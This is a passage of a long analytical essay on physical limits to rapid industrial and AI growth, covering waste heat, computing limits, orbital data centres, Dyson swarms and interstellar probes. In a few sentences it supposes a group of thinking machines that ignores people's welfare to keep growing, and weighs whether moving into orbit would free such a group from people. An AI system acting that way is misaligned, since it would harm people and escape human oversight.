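The formula underestimates warming because it assumes the atmosphere stays the same. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam get 0.36 °C for 1.2 watts per square metre, while detailed climate simulations of the same regions gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Balbi and Lingam also cite ecological models in which a fast warming of 6 °C would collapse biodiversity worldwide.

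At higher temperatures the formula greatly underestimates warming. Abbot and Malani cite climate models in which 10% to 21% more sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse, where warming causes more warming until the planet is uninhabitable. If waste heat acts like extra sunlight, this would take 24 to 50 watts of it per square metre, for which the formula gives only 7 to 14 °C of warming. If people are to remain on Earth, the limit therefore comes after nine or ten doublings, and life would become miserable before then.

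Abbot and Malani find that if power use grows by 2.3% a year, doubling every 30 years, Earth would reach a runaway greenhouse in about 300 years. If power use doubled every year, Earth would reach it in about ten.

### Sunlight and newly released heat

These numbers apply to energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up, in uranium or coal for example. Sunlight is different, because most of it turns into heat whether or not anybody uses it first. A solar panel warms the planet only if it reflects less light than whatever it covers. If the Earth reflects a fraction A of sunlight and the panels reflect a, Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat from a power supply P as

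Q = P (A − a)/(1 − a)

The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, so perfectly black solar panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power. Using them would postpone the heat limit by just under two doublings.

The formula assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into power. Real panels convert about a fifth, so they absorb five watts to deliver one, and the extra heat rises to 1.5 watts per watt of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three. Panels would add more than 1.5 watts on bright desert sand and almost none on dark seawater. But an industry that stayed on land would run out of space after eight doublings anyway.

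A sunshade in space could also let the industry release more waste heat. If it blocked all sunlight, the industry could double about three more times before causing a runaway greenhouse, but by then there would be no plants or solar power left.

### Whether the limits are too far away to matter

Abbot and Malani do not think the heat limit is close. They point out that economic output is a sum of prices, which can rise without extra energy. A pill that prevented dementia, for example, would add enormous value and take very little energy to make. World output per unit of energy has risen by about 1.2% a year since 1965. Their model is extremely sensitive to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With one plausible value, the heat limit arrives in under 100 years, and with another it never arrives.

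This is a good reply to people who predict the end of economic growth, but it hardly raises the limit on a self-copying industry. That industry grows by making more steel, aluminium and machinery, and Binder measures its growth in physical output. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, so perfect efficiency would give them only about one more doubling of output from the same energy.

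Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, address the limits more directly. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, and they think land and energy are unlikely to prevent it. They estimate that energy use could grow by three orders of magnitude and built-up land by two. They argue that even two orders of magnitude would be enough for explosive growth, as long as the shift to full automation took no more than 20 years.

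The paper's figure for sunlight is about a quarter of what the Earth intercepts, and its figure for human power use is twice the usual one. With both corrected, human power use could grow by nearly four orders of magnitude before it equaled the sunlight the Earth absorbs. But the runaway greenhouse would start after growth of about three orders of magnitude, so the paper's answer is roughly right for a planet that people can live on.

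The arithmetic supports Erdil and Besiroglu's main point, that physical limits on Earth are much too distant to stop explosive growth from starting. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, so a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, would take about 17 years, and ten doublings would take 26. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even, and their doubts concern matters such as regulation and how quickly AI can take over work.

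If output doubled every year from 2040 and energy use rose with it, the industry would run out of land or overheat the planet by about 2050, so its growth would have to stop.

A group that did not care about people or other life could continue for about five more doublings, or five more years, before the Earth became too hot for its machines. Two doublings beyond the last row of the table, the formula gives a surface temperature of about 158 °C, which is too hot for ordinary chips.

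Abbot and Malani mention moving the industry into space as a better solution, since its waste heat would then no longer warm the Earth. There is plenty of power there, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

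## A computer built around the Sun

The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 44 doublings above the 20 terawatts people use today. An industry that left the Earth and kept doubling its power use every year could be using all of it within half a century. A group of thinking machines would probably use much of that power for more thinking, and how much thinking one star can support depends mainly on heat.

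### The price of erasing a bit

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a 0 or a 1. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, ln 2 is about 0.69, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before the erasure the memory could hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it always holds a 0, so it has become more orderly. Total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must become more disorderly by taking in heat.

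At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's output would therefore pay for

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second

To convert this into a number of human brains, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, guess that a perfect conventional chip would erase about ten bits per arithmetic step, and that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁴ steps in a lifetime of learning, or about 10¹⁵ per second over 30 years. With perfect chips, the Sun could then power about 10³¹ brains, more than a billion trillion for every person alive. With chips that manage 10¹³ steps per joule, their figure for 2025, it could power about 4 × 10²⁴ brains, or over 400 trillion per person.

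### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Landauer's limit concerns energy that turns into heat. Quantum mechanics also limits what a computer can do with the energy it holds. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs a certain minimum time to change into a clearly different state, which means that

operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Each joule allows about 6 × 10³³ operations a second, and the computer can keep the joule and use it again. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't help, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly.

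Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits. For a single proton this comes to 44 bits, according to Sandberg. He also worked it out for the whole solar system, but he used a radius about a thousand times too small. With the right one, everything within Pluto's orbit could hold about 4 × 10⁸⁶ bits.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated what these laws would allow a one-kilogram, one-litre computer to do. If all its mass became usable energy (E = mc²), it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd estimated its memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits by counting the states available to a litre of radiation with that much energy. Bekenstein's formula would allow some 10⁴² bits, so it is a very loose limit here.

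Nobody could build this laptop. Its memory would be at nearly 600 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares it to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". The radiation would exert a pressure of about 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals on the case, nearly 200 million times the pressure that Sandberg estimates would crush diamond.

Even in a magic case, the laptop would have to correct its errors. Correcting an error means erasing it, which releases heat that has to leave through the surface. Lloyd calculated that the laptop would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion operations. At that error rate, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts flowing in and out, slightly more than the Sun's output.

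Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. In principle, it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second without exploding. But heat would stop such machines long before the Margolus–Levitin bound did. If just one operation in a billion erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 29 gigawatts, about half of what all the world's data centres draw now.

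### Computing without erasing

In theory, Lloyd's laptop performs 4,000 times more operations per second than the whole Sun could power if each operation erased a bit. Both figures are right, because a computer doesn't have to erase a bit at every step.

Flipping a bit, for example, loses no information, since anyone who sees the result knows what the bit was before. Combining two bits with AND does lose information, because the answer is 1 only if both bits were 1, so an answer of 0 could have come from any of three starting pairs. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation in steps that lose no information. It saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the whole calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. This takes extra steps and memory, but not a prohibitive amount.

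Reversible computing could therefore raise the limit for a Sun-powered computer far above 10⁴⁷ operations a second, but the computer would still produce some heat. Correcting an error is irreversible because many possible wrong states must become the same right one. A computer that observes the outside world also eventually fills its memory and has to erase some observations, which releases heat.

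Cold helps with the errors. If each bit sits behind an energy barrier E, the chance that random heat knocks it over is roughly

e^(−E/kT)

The chance that a thermal fluctuation will overcome an energy barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a chemical bond, is one in 30 billion at 300 kelvins and less than one in 10³¹ at 100 kelvins.

Reversible machines also have to run slowly to stay efficient. In many designs the energy lost per step rises in proportion to speed, as with drag on a slow boat. Running ten times slower then cuts the loss per step to a tenth, so the same power can support ten times as many steps per second, but this takes a hundred times as many processors. That trade-off might suit a patient group with plenty of matter. It would suit a group in a race much less, for the same reason that fast minds in competition can't pause without falling behind.

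Lloyd mentions working reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. No known law requires a minimum number of erasures per step, so the 10⁴⁷ limit applies strictly to erasures and restricts computation only in practice.

### Why a fast mind needs a large radiator

A computer in space has to radiate its heat away, and a perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates

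σT⁴

watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvins that is about 460 watts. Heat comes from the whole volume of a computer but leaves only through its surface, so large computers run hotter than small ones. Sandberg works out that a solid ball producing P watts per cubic metre can have a radius of at most

r = 3σT⁴/P

A human brain produces about 15,000 watts of heat per cubic metre. A ball of brain tissue floating in space at 300 kelvins could therefore be at most nine centimetres in radius, about the size of a head.

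If the tissue thought a million times faster and used the same energy per thought, the ball would have to be smaller than a bacterium. A fast mind therefore needs pipes to carry its heat to radiators elsewhere. The 20-megawatt mind, which has to fit within 3 metres to keep its parts synchronised, would need 43,000 square metres of radiating surface, or about six football pitches. Thin panels that radiate from both faces would need only half that area.

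High density causes the same problem. Sandberg considers a molecular computer with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, all switching 10¹⁵ times a second. If every switch erased a bit, each cubic centimetre would release 2.8 million watts and turn to vapour. The designer can run the parts more slowly or spread them out, which lengthens the delay between them.

The best temperature for the computers depends on whether energy or radiator area is scarcer. Erasing a bit takes half as much energy at half the temperature, so a group short of energy should keep its computers cold. But a square metre of radiator at half the temperature emits only a sixteenth as much heat, which allows only an eighth as many erasures, so a group short of radiator area should run its computers as hot as the hardware allows.

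### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI computers in orbit, where they will have to deal with this on a small scale. SpaceX has applied to launch a million data-centre satellites and talks of adding 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. SpaceX's application called the million satellites "a first step" towards harnessing the Sun's full power, Fortune (2026) reported. The Sun's output is nearly four million billion times the 100 gigawatts SpaceX hopes to add each year.

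The hardware is further along than you would expect from these numbers. A Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has already run a language model in orbit. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) describes a computing platform that Nvidia designed for SpaceX's satellites. According to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026), the platform fits 72 AI chips into a third of the usual space and should fly in 2027.

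Solar panels in orbit can avoid night and clouds, and they don't need local planning approval. Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, warns that cooling may be the biggest obstacle, but Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) calls cooling surprisingly manageable.

These area estimates support Forethought's position. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes AI1, a 150-kilowatt SpaceX satellite. It would need about 330 square metres of radiating surface at 300 kelvins. A panel that radiated from both faces could be half that size, a little over half a tennis court. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.1 square kilometres of these two-sided radiators and, at 22% efficiency, about 3.3 square kilometres of solar panels. The radiators would therefore be about a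 third the size of the solar panels, which nobody considers impossible. In practice the radiators would have to be somewhat larger, because they would also absorb sunlight and heat from the Earth.

Weight is the harder part. The International Space Station's radiators get rid of about 13 watts per kilogram, so a gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of them. Forethought estimates that warmer radiators made of thin carbon fibre could manage 175 watts per kilogram, cutting the total to 5,700 tonnes. At $100 per kilogram, launching the heavier radiators would cost $7.7 billion and the lighter ones $0.6 billion, compared with about $26 billion for the computers. But launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought wrote, and nobody has flown radiators as light as the carbon fibre ones at close to the necessary scale.

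Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, set out Google's plan for running AI chips on satellites, with an example cluster of 81 satellites two kilometres across. Google's engineers expect the launch price to reach $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if SpaceX launches about 180 Starship rockets a year. The problems they have yet to solve include moving heat from the chips to the radiators. Because chips heat up unevenly, *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends software that tracks which calculations heat which part of the satellite and moves or postpones work accordingly.

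*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead proposes combining the solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel. A black panel at the Earth's distance from the Sun that radiates from both sides settles at 58 °C, whether or not chips use some of the power, because that power still ends up as heat. AI chips slow themselves down at around 83 °C, which leaves a margin of 25 degrees, so cooling in orbit is a practical limit but not an especially severe one.

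Repairs may be a bigger problem. Forethought assumes about 9% of the chips would fail each year with nobody there to replace them, so a satellite would lose 38% of its computing power in five years. It doubts that a meaningful share of the world's AI computing will be in orbit before 2030, unless AI speeds up development, but thinks much of the new capacity could go there during the 2030s.

A group that moved into such satellites would gain little independence from people. It would still get its chips and rockets from Earth, and Forethought points out that satellites are easier to destroy than buildings.

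### Taking Mercury apart

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an old civilisation would surround its star with collectors. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* summarises his argument that growth of 1% a year multiplies an industry by about a trillion in 3,000 years, which is more than any planet can support. Dyson proposed using the material in Jupiter, which would take about 10³⁷ joules to pull apart, or 800 years of the Sun's entire output.

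*Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* (Smith, 2022) concludes that a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate satellites, would be a better design than the solid shell people often picture. The satellites don't have to hold each other up, and each one starts producing power as soon as it is in place.

Mercury is a more convenient source of material than Jupiter. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes dismantling Mercury to build a swarm at about the planet's current distance from the Sun. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms and is mostly metal and rock. Half of that mass, made into reflectors, would cover a full sphere at that distance with 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun produces in 79 minutes.

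Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that throw rock into space, other machines turn the rock into solar collectors, and the collectors beam power back to Mercury to throw more rock. They assume that collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting rock, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, and most of its mass would leave in the last four.

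Most of the 31 years is spent waiting for factories to process material, and almost none of it waiting for energy. By the same figures, a collector generates the energy used to make it in less than three days. If processing took one year instead of five, the job would take roughly a decade. Full automation matters far more than processing time, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume it. They were asking what a civilisation could do over thousands of years, and they don't estimate when the first square kilometre would be built.

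A serious flaw in the plan is that Mercury would overheat. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that by the end, much of the Sun's power would be arriving at the planet, and any power not used to lift rock would heat it. If all the Sun's output became heat there, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvins to radiate it away. The launch machines would melt long before that, so the group would have to limit the power, which would make the job take longer.

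| Highest surface temperature | What happens at that temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | The ground stays solid | 13,500 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids melt | 53 years |

These times are optimistic because they assume that half the energy goes into lifting. If only a tenth did, as Armstrong and Sandberg suppose, and the rest became heat on the planet, every time in the table would be nine times as long.

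Using less of Mercury avoids most of the problem. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the reflectors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Without its supporting struts, enough iron film to cover the sphere would have a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Even if half the rock were useless, lifting enough of it with the surface at 1,000 kelvins would take about 45 years on the blogger's assumption. The asteroid belt also contains about seven times as much material as the film needs, in small pieces that have weak gravity and plenty of surface to shed heat. Building a swarm within a century of the first automated mine therefore looks physically possible, though dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years does not.

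### Where to put the computers

A complete swarm would be harder to cool than a lone panel. A lone panel radiates from both faces, but in a complete swarm the inner faces point at other hot panels, so heat escapes only from the outside. At Mercury's distance, the swarm would settle at about 630 kelvins, or 360 °C, which would ruin today's chips. To stay at 300 kelvins, it would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, a little beyond Mars. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that larger sphere comes to 200 grams per square metre, twice the weight of Binder's disposable plastic panels.

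A signal takes 29 minutes to cross such a swarm. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, that is 54 years. The swarm would therefore be a population of minds, or one mind that rarely made a decision as a whole.

A larger, colder shell would use less energy per erasure. Sandberg calculated that the best radius for erasing bits is about 4,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where the shell would be at 6 kelvins. His paper states a rate of 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures a second, but his formula gives about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸, only 27 times the rate at 300 kelvins. A signal would take 52 days to cross the shell. Even at one gram per square metre, the shell would weigh twice as much as all the planets combined. Sandberg calls it far too large to be practical.

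### How much growth is left

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far AI could improve before it reached limits like these. They measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware. A program that learns the same things with a tenth of the arithmetic has ten times the effective compute. They estimate 33 orders of magnitude of possible improvement, though they call the work a rough note and say the limits could be higher.

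| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude in the note | After the checks below |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 8 to 16 |
| Better chips | 6 | about 5 |
| More chips, powered on Earth | 5 | about 4 |
| More chips, powered in space | 9 | about 10 |
| Total | 33 | 27 to 35 |

The figure for software is the weakest. Before GPT-6 existed, Davidson and colleagues guessed that training it would take 10²⁹ arithmetic steps, 100,000 times as many as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. If a step in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. They then added four to twelve more orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution designs without foresight, and took the middle of the range.

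OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and 10²⁹ steps looks too high for its training. At 10¹³ steps per joule, that many steps would take 1.2 gigawatts for 100 days with every chip at full speed. Chips in training usually run at less than half their top speed, so training would need closer to three gigawatts, probably more than OpenAI had for one training run. Using 10²⁸ instead would lower the estimate by one order of magnitude. That is a small change compared with the range of four to twelve orders of magnitude, which is a judgment about how much better than a brain a learning machine could be. GPT-6 also knows far more than any one person, so comparing it with a single human lifetime exaggerates its inefficiency.

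The estimate for chips has a firmer basis. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 3 × 10¹² eight-bit steps per joule, and the best chips of 2026 are close to the 10¹³ that Davidson and colleagues assumed. The figure of ten erasures per step is doubtful, because multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes several hundred logic gates, and most of those gates lose information in an ordinary chip. Counting those losses leaves room for about five orders of magnitude of improvement instead of six. Reversible gates would recover the missing order of magnitude and possibly allow much more.

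For growth on Earth, Davidson and colleagues multiply energy use by 3,000 and AI's share of electricity by 100. Multiplying today's energy use by 3,000 gives 60,000 terawatts, ten times what dense solar panels on all the land could supply. AI's share has also grown since the data they used, so it has less room to rise. Their estimate for Earth therefore has to be reduced by one order of magnitude. This reduction doesn't apply in space, where the Sun's total output sets the limit. A swarm that turned a third of that output into electricity would produce about ten orders of magnitude more than the panels on Earth.

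Hardware alone could thus grow by about 19 orders of magnitude, even without reversible computing. At one doubling a year, that would take 63 years. The physical limits on computing are too far away to prevent a rapid improvement in AI from starting, and they would not stop it until long afterwards.

Even this much computing would leave some problems out of reach. If a computer 10¹⁹ times bigger than today's solved the Schrödinger equation directly, on the same ten-point grid as before, it could handle only six more electrons than today's can.

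## Travel to other stars and galaxies

Benford and Bostrom agreed that nothing travels faster than light. Bostrom thought this only limited how fast the galaxy could be explored, while Benford thought it ruled exploration out. Travel times support Bostrom on this point. A ship moving at a tenth of light speed would reach the nearest star in 42 years and the far edge of the galaxy in about 750,000 years. The galaxy is around 10 billion years old, so a patient group would have plenty of time. Whether it could build ships that fast depends mostly on braking and dust, and much less on energy.

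### The energy of a fast kilogram

Getting a mass m up to speed v takes at least this much energy:

K = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At everyday speeds this is almost exactly the ½mv² of school physics. As a ship approaches light speed, γ grows without limit, so no finite energy can get it to light speed.

| Speed | γ | Energy for one kilogram | Equivalent in present world power use |
|---|---|---|---|
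| 10% of light speed | 1.005 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules | 23 seconds |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 1.67 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ joules | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 7.1 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules | 7.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 22 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules | 27 hours |

Going from 50% to 99% of light speed slightly less than doubles a ship's speed but multiplies its kinetic energy by 39. The higher speed also shortens the trip for the traveller, because clocks on board run slow by the factor γ. At 99% of light speed, the 2.5 million light-years to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 360,000 years of ship's time.

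Present spacecraft are much slower than this. The astrophysicist Robin Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, gives the record as 0.064% of light speed, which the Parker Solar Probe reached while falling past the Sun. New Horizons, which flew past Pluto, would need about 150,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. Proposed craft would be much faster. Project Daedalus, a 1970s design for a fusion rocket, might have reached 12% of light speed, and Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to push tiny sails with lasers, aimed for 20%.

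### What to send

A group could send one machine instead of a colony. The machine would land on an asteroid and build everything else there, including more machines like itself. Armstrong and Sandberg call this machine a replicator and assume it weighs 30 grams.

They based that figure on living things. An acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into an oak, a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. A replicator would have to be heavier, since it would need to move about, extract metals from rock and carry an AI. Data storage would add little weight. By their calculation, a gram of diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as 0s and 1s could hold all the world's data as of about 2011, plus a map of every brain in Britain.

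The comparison with an acorn makes the task look too easy, though. An acorn lands in soil, with air, water and a biosphere that has suited oaks for millions of years, and nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that could start an industry on bare rock. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore also consider a 500-tonne replicator, the weight of one that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using very cautious assumptions. It would take 500 years to copy itself.

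### Why stopping is harder than starting

The launcher can stay at home. It can be a magnetic gun or a laser far heavier than the ship, and the group can use it again. Nobody is waiting at the other end to catch the first ship, so it has to bring its own brakes. If the brakes are a rocket, the fuel has to slow down the rest of the fuel as well as the cargo, and the total mass climbs exponentially:

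starting mass / final mass = [(1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c)]^(1/2u)

Here u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg take u as 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. A fission rocket stopping from half of light speed needs a mass ratio of about a million, so stopping 30 grams of cargo takes a 31-tonne rocket. The rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter to stop the same cargo from 99% of light speed.

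An exhaust at 4% of light speed moves at 12,000 kilometres per second, over 2,000 times faster than the exhaust of the best chemical rockets. Nobody has built an engine that can do this. Armstrong and Sandberg get the 4% figure by assuming that 90% of the uranium splits and that nearly all the energy pushes the exhaust backwards. They admit that this may be their least cautious assumption. If the engine used the energy half as efficiently, the rocket would need about 300 times the mass, or over 9,000 tonnes.

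They also don't discuss whether the engine could keep running as the rocket shrinks. They assume that the rocket burns its own structure until only the 30 grams are left, but uranium needs most of a kilogram to sustain a chain reaction even in ideal conditions, so the engine would stop well before then. If the last working stage weighed 30 kilograms, the probe would be a thousand times heavier, and launching it would take a thousand times as much energy.

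A ship might need less fuel if it slowed down with a magnetic sail, a large loop of current that pushes against the magnetic field and thin gas of the galaxy ahead. A good sail would more than make up for a poor rocket, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave such methods out to keep their estimate cautious.

They also mention letting the expansion of the universe slow a probe as it coasts between galaxies. This needs no fuel but is extremely slow. The probe's momentum halves each time the distances between galaxies double, so a probe launched at 99% of light speed would take about 110 billion years to slow to 1%, which is still 3,000 kilometres per second.

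Braking is much easier at lower speeds. To brake from a tenth of light speed, the fission rocket needs to weigh only 12.5 times as much as its cargo. With Freitas's 500-tonne replicator as cargo, the whole ship would weigh about 6,300 tonnes. If the launcher wasted half its energy, launching the ship would take as much energy as the world uses in nine years at its present rate. An industry on Earth that had doubled ten times could supply that in a little over three days. A group could therefore set out for nearby stars before it had built anything around the Sun.

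Even this slow version would fill the galaxy fairly quickly. If each hop covered 10 light-years in 100 years, and copying the replicator took another 500, the frontier would move 10 light-years every 600 years and reach the far edge of the galaxy in about 4.5 million years.

### Dust

The space between galaxies contains hardly any dust, but at these speeds a single grain can destroy a ship. Armstrong and Sandberg assume an unshielded probe that can survive an impact of about 800,000 joules, roughly a grenade blast, and repair itself afterwards. A grain a hundredth of a millimetre across carries that much energy at 99% of light speed. At half of light speed, a grain would have to be 40 times heavier to carry the same energy.

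The chance that a probe arrives is

e^(−dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the area the probe presents to the dust and ρ the number of dangerous grains in a given volume. For a probe with an area of one square centimetre, going as far as it could ever get at 99% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg put the chance at about 1 in 31. They would send 40 probes to each galaxy to guarantee that one arrives. It isn't much of a guarantee, because 40 attempts at those odds leave a 27% chance that every probe is lost. For a 99% chance of success at the greatest distance, the group would need about 140.

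The group could send more probes to make up for losses, but the number needed rises exponentially with the area each probe presents to the dust. Doubling that area cuts the share that survive from 1 in 31 to about 1 in 940. A 5-kilogram probe could perhaps fold itself into a thin rod a few metres long. To present the same area, the 35-tonne fission probe would have to be a uranium needle 18 kilometres long. A thicker ship would hit more grains, though it could also carry a shield and survive larger ones.

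By Armstrong and Sandberg's formula, a probe facing ten times as much coarse dust would still travel about 380 million light-years on average before a fatal hit, or 150 times the distance to Andromeda. This result is more optimistic than their warning that so much dust would make it problematic to leave even the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way. A post-singularity group could cross the largest distances only in stages, building new probes at each stop.

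Space inside galaxies is much dustier than the space between them. Armstrong and Sandberg think this may make it impossible to launch the fastest probes straight from the Sun, so they suggest staging points thousands of light-years outside the Milky Way. This would add little time, but a staging point would need its own source of power because it would be far from the Sun.

### Six hours of sunlight

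Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes to every reachable galaxy from the start, instead of spreading gradually from star to star, as galactic expansion is usually pictured. A probe that coasts for a billion years uses no more fuel than one that coasts for a thousand, so distant galaxies are little harder to reach than near ones, except that the probe must pass through more dust. Each probe that arrived would build its own swarm of solar collectors and launch smaller, slower probes to all the stars around it. Probes would then reach nearly every star within two or three generations of replication.

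The power would come from a completed Dyson swarm that delivers a third of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the launchers waste half of that power.

| Brakes | Speed | Mass of probe | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
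| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kilogram | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

With 500-tonne replicators, the times rise to between about 750 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg correctly reply that this is still negligible on a cosmic scale, but the six-hour figure does depend on assuming a much lighter replicator.

Six hours is also only the time needed to collect the energy. Launching 1.5 billion fusion probes in that time would mean 70,000 launches a second. To reach half the speed of light at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, roughly the acceleration that the electronics in artillery shells withstand, a probe would need a gun barrel 140 million kilometres long, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams would not need a barrel. Armstrong and Sandberg mention several such methods without designing one,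 and say it would be very surprising if none of them worked.

The antimatter row holds only if the group can turn energy into antimatter without loss. Today's accelerators convert less than a billionth of the energy they use. At that efficiency, the swarm would need more than 18,000 years to make the fuel.

None of these corrections makes the journey impossible. They lengthen the preparation from hours to weeks or millennia, which is still short compared with a trip of billions of years. The plan could therefore work even if its energy estimates were very wrong. The main uncertainties are whether a small replicator can work at all and whether it would still work after drifting through space for so long.

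### The silence of other galaxies

If the trip is this easy, someone else should already have made it, but nobody has obviously arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated how many galaxies probes could have reached us from by now. They found about 2.6 million for probes that left two billion years ago at half of light speed, and 388 million for probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed.

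Corbet explains the silence by supposing that technology levels off. On this view, our galaxy contains a fair number of civilisations somewhat more advanced than ours, but none ever builds a Dyson swarm. They might be able to send out self-copying probes, but they would stop because they would learn little from visiting more dull red stars after the first thousand. They would also worry about the probes turning on them. Corbet adds that a singularity may never happen, and that if it did, it would affect the virtual world far more than the physical one.

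That last remark is close to Benford's view, and Corbet gives little support for it. Americans use less energy per person than they did in 1979, which is some evidence for a plateau. But they also buy many goods made with energy used in other countries, and the world's total energy use has kept rising. Corbet derives no physical limit that would stop technology at that level, so the plateau is a guess about a practical limit.

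The argument from boredom assumes that explorers want only knowledge. A group that wants energy or room gains as much from the ten-thousandth star as from the first. Armstrong and Sandberg also point out that the argument works only if everyone capable of leaving lacks interest. A few enthusiasts, or a few dissidents who wanted to get away, would be enough to start, and others might go to stop a rival from getting there first.

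The lack of any sign of alien civilizations should make us less confident that replicators survive the trip, and it is better evidence than Corbet's explanations for it. But we would also see no sign of aliens if travel were easy and intelligent life almost never arose, and nobody knows how often it does.

### Why growth has to slow down

The speed of light does impose a severe limit on a group that spreads through space, though it is a limit on growth. Suppose the group expands in every direction at a fixed speed v and uses everything it reaches. After t years it occupies a sphere of radius vt, so its resources R are proportional to t³, and they grow at the rate

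(1/R) dR/dt = 3/t

Faster ships bring in more resources in total, but they don't make the total grow at a higher percentage rate. That rate is at most 2% a year after 150 years and 0.3% after 1,000 years. The sphere takes about a quarter of its current age to double in volume.

Explosive growth can happen on Earth and around the Sun, but it can't continue among the stars, because ships can't travel faster than light. An industry that doubled every year would use all of the Sun's output after about half a century. By then, ships that had left at light speed at the start would need another 13 years to double the volume of space they had reached. A century later, the group's resources would be growing more slowly than today's world economy.

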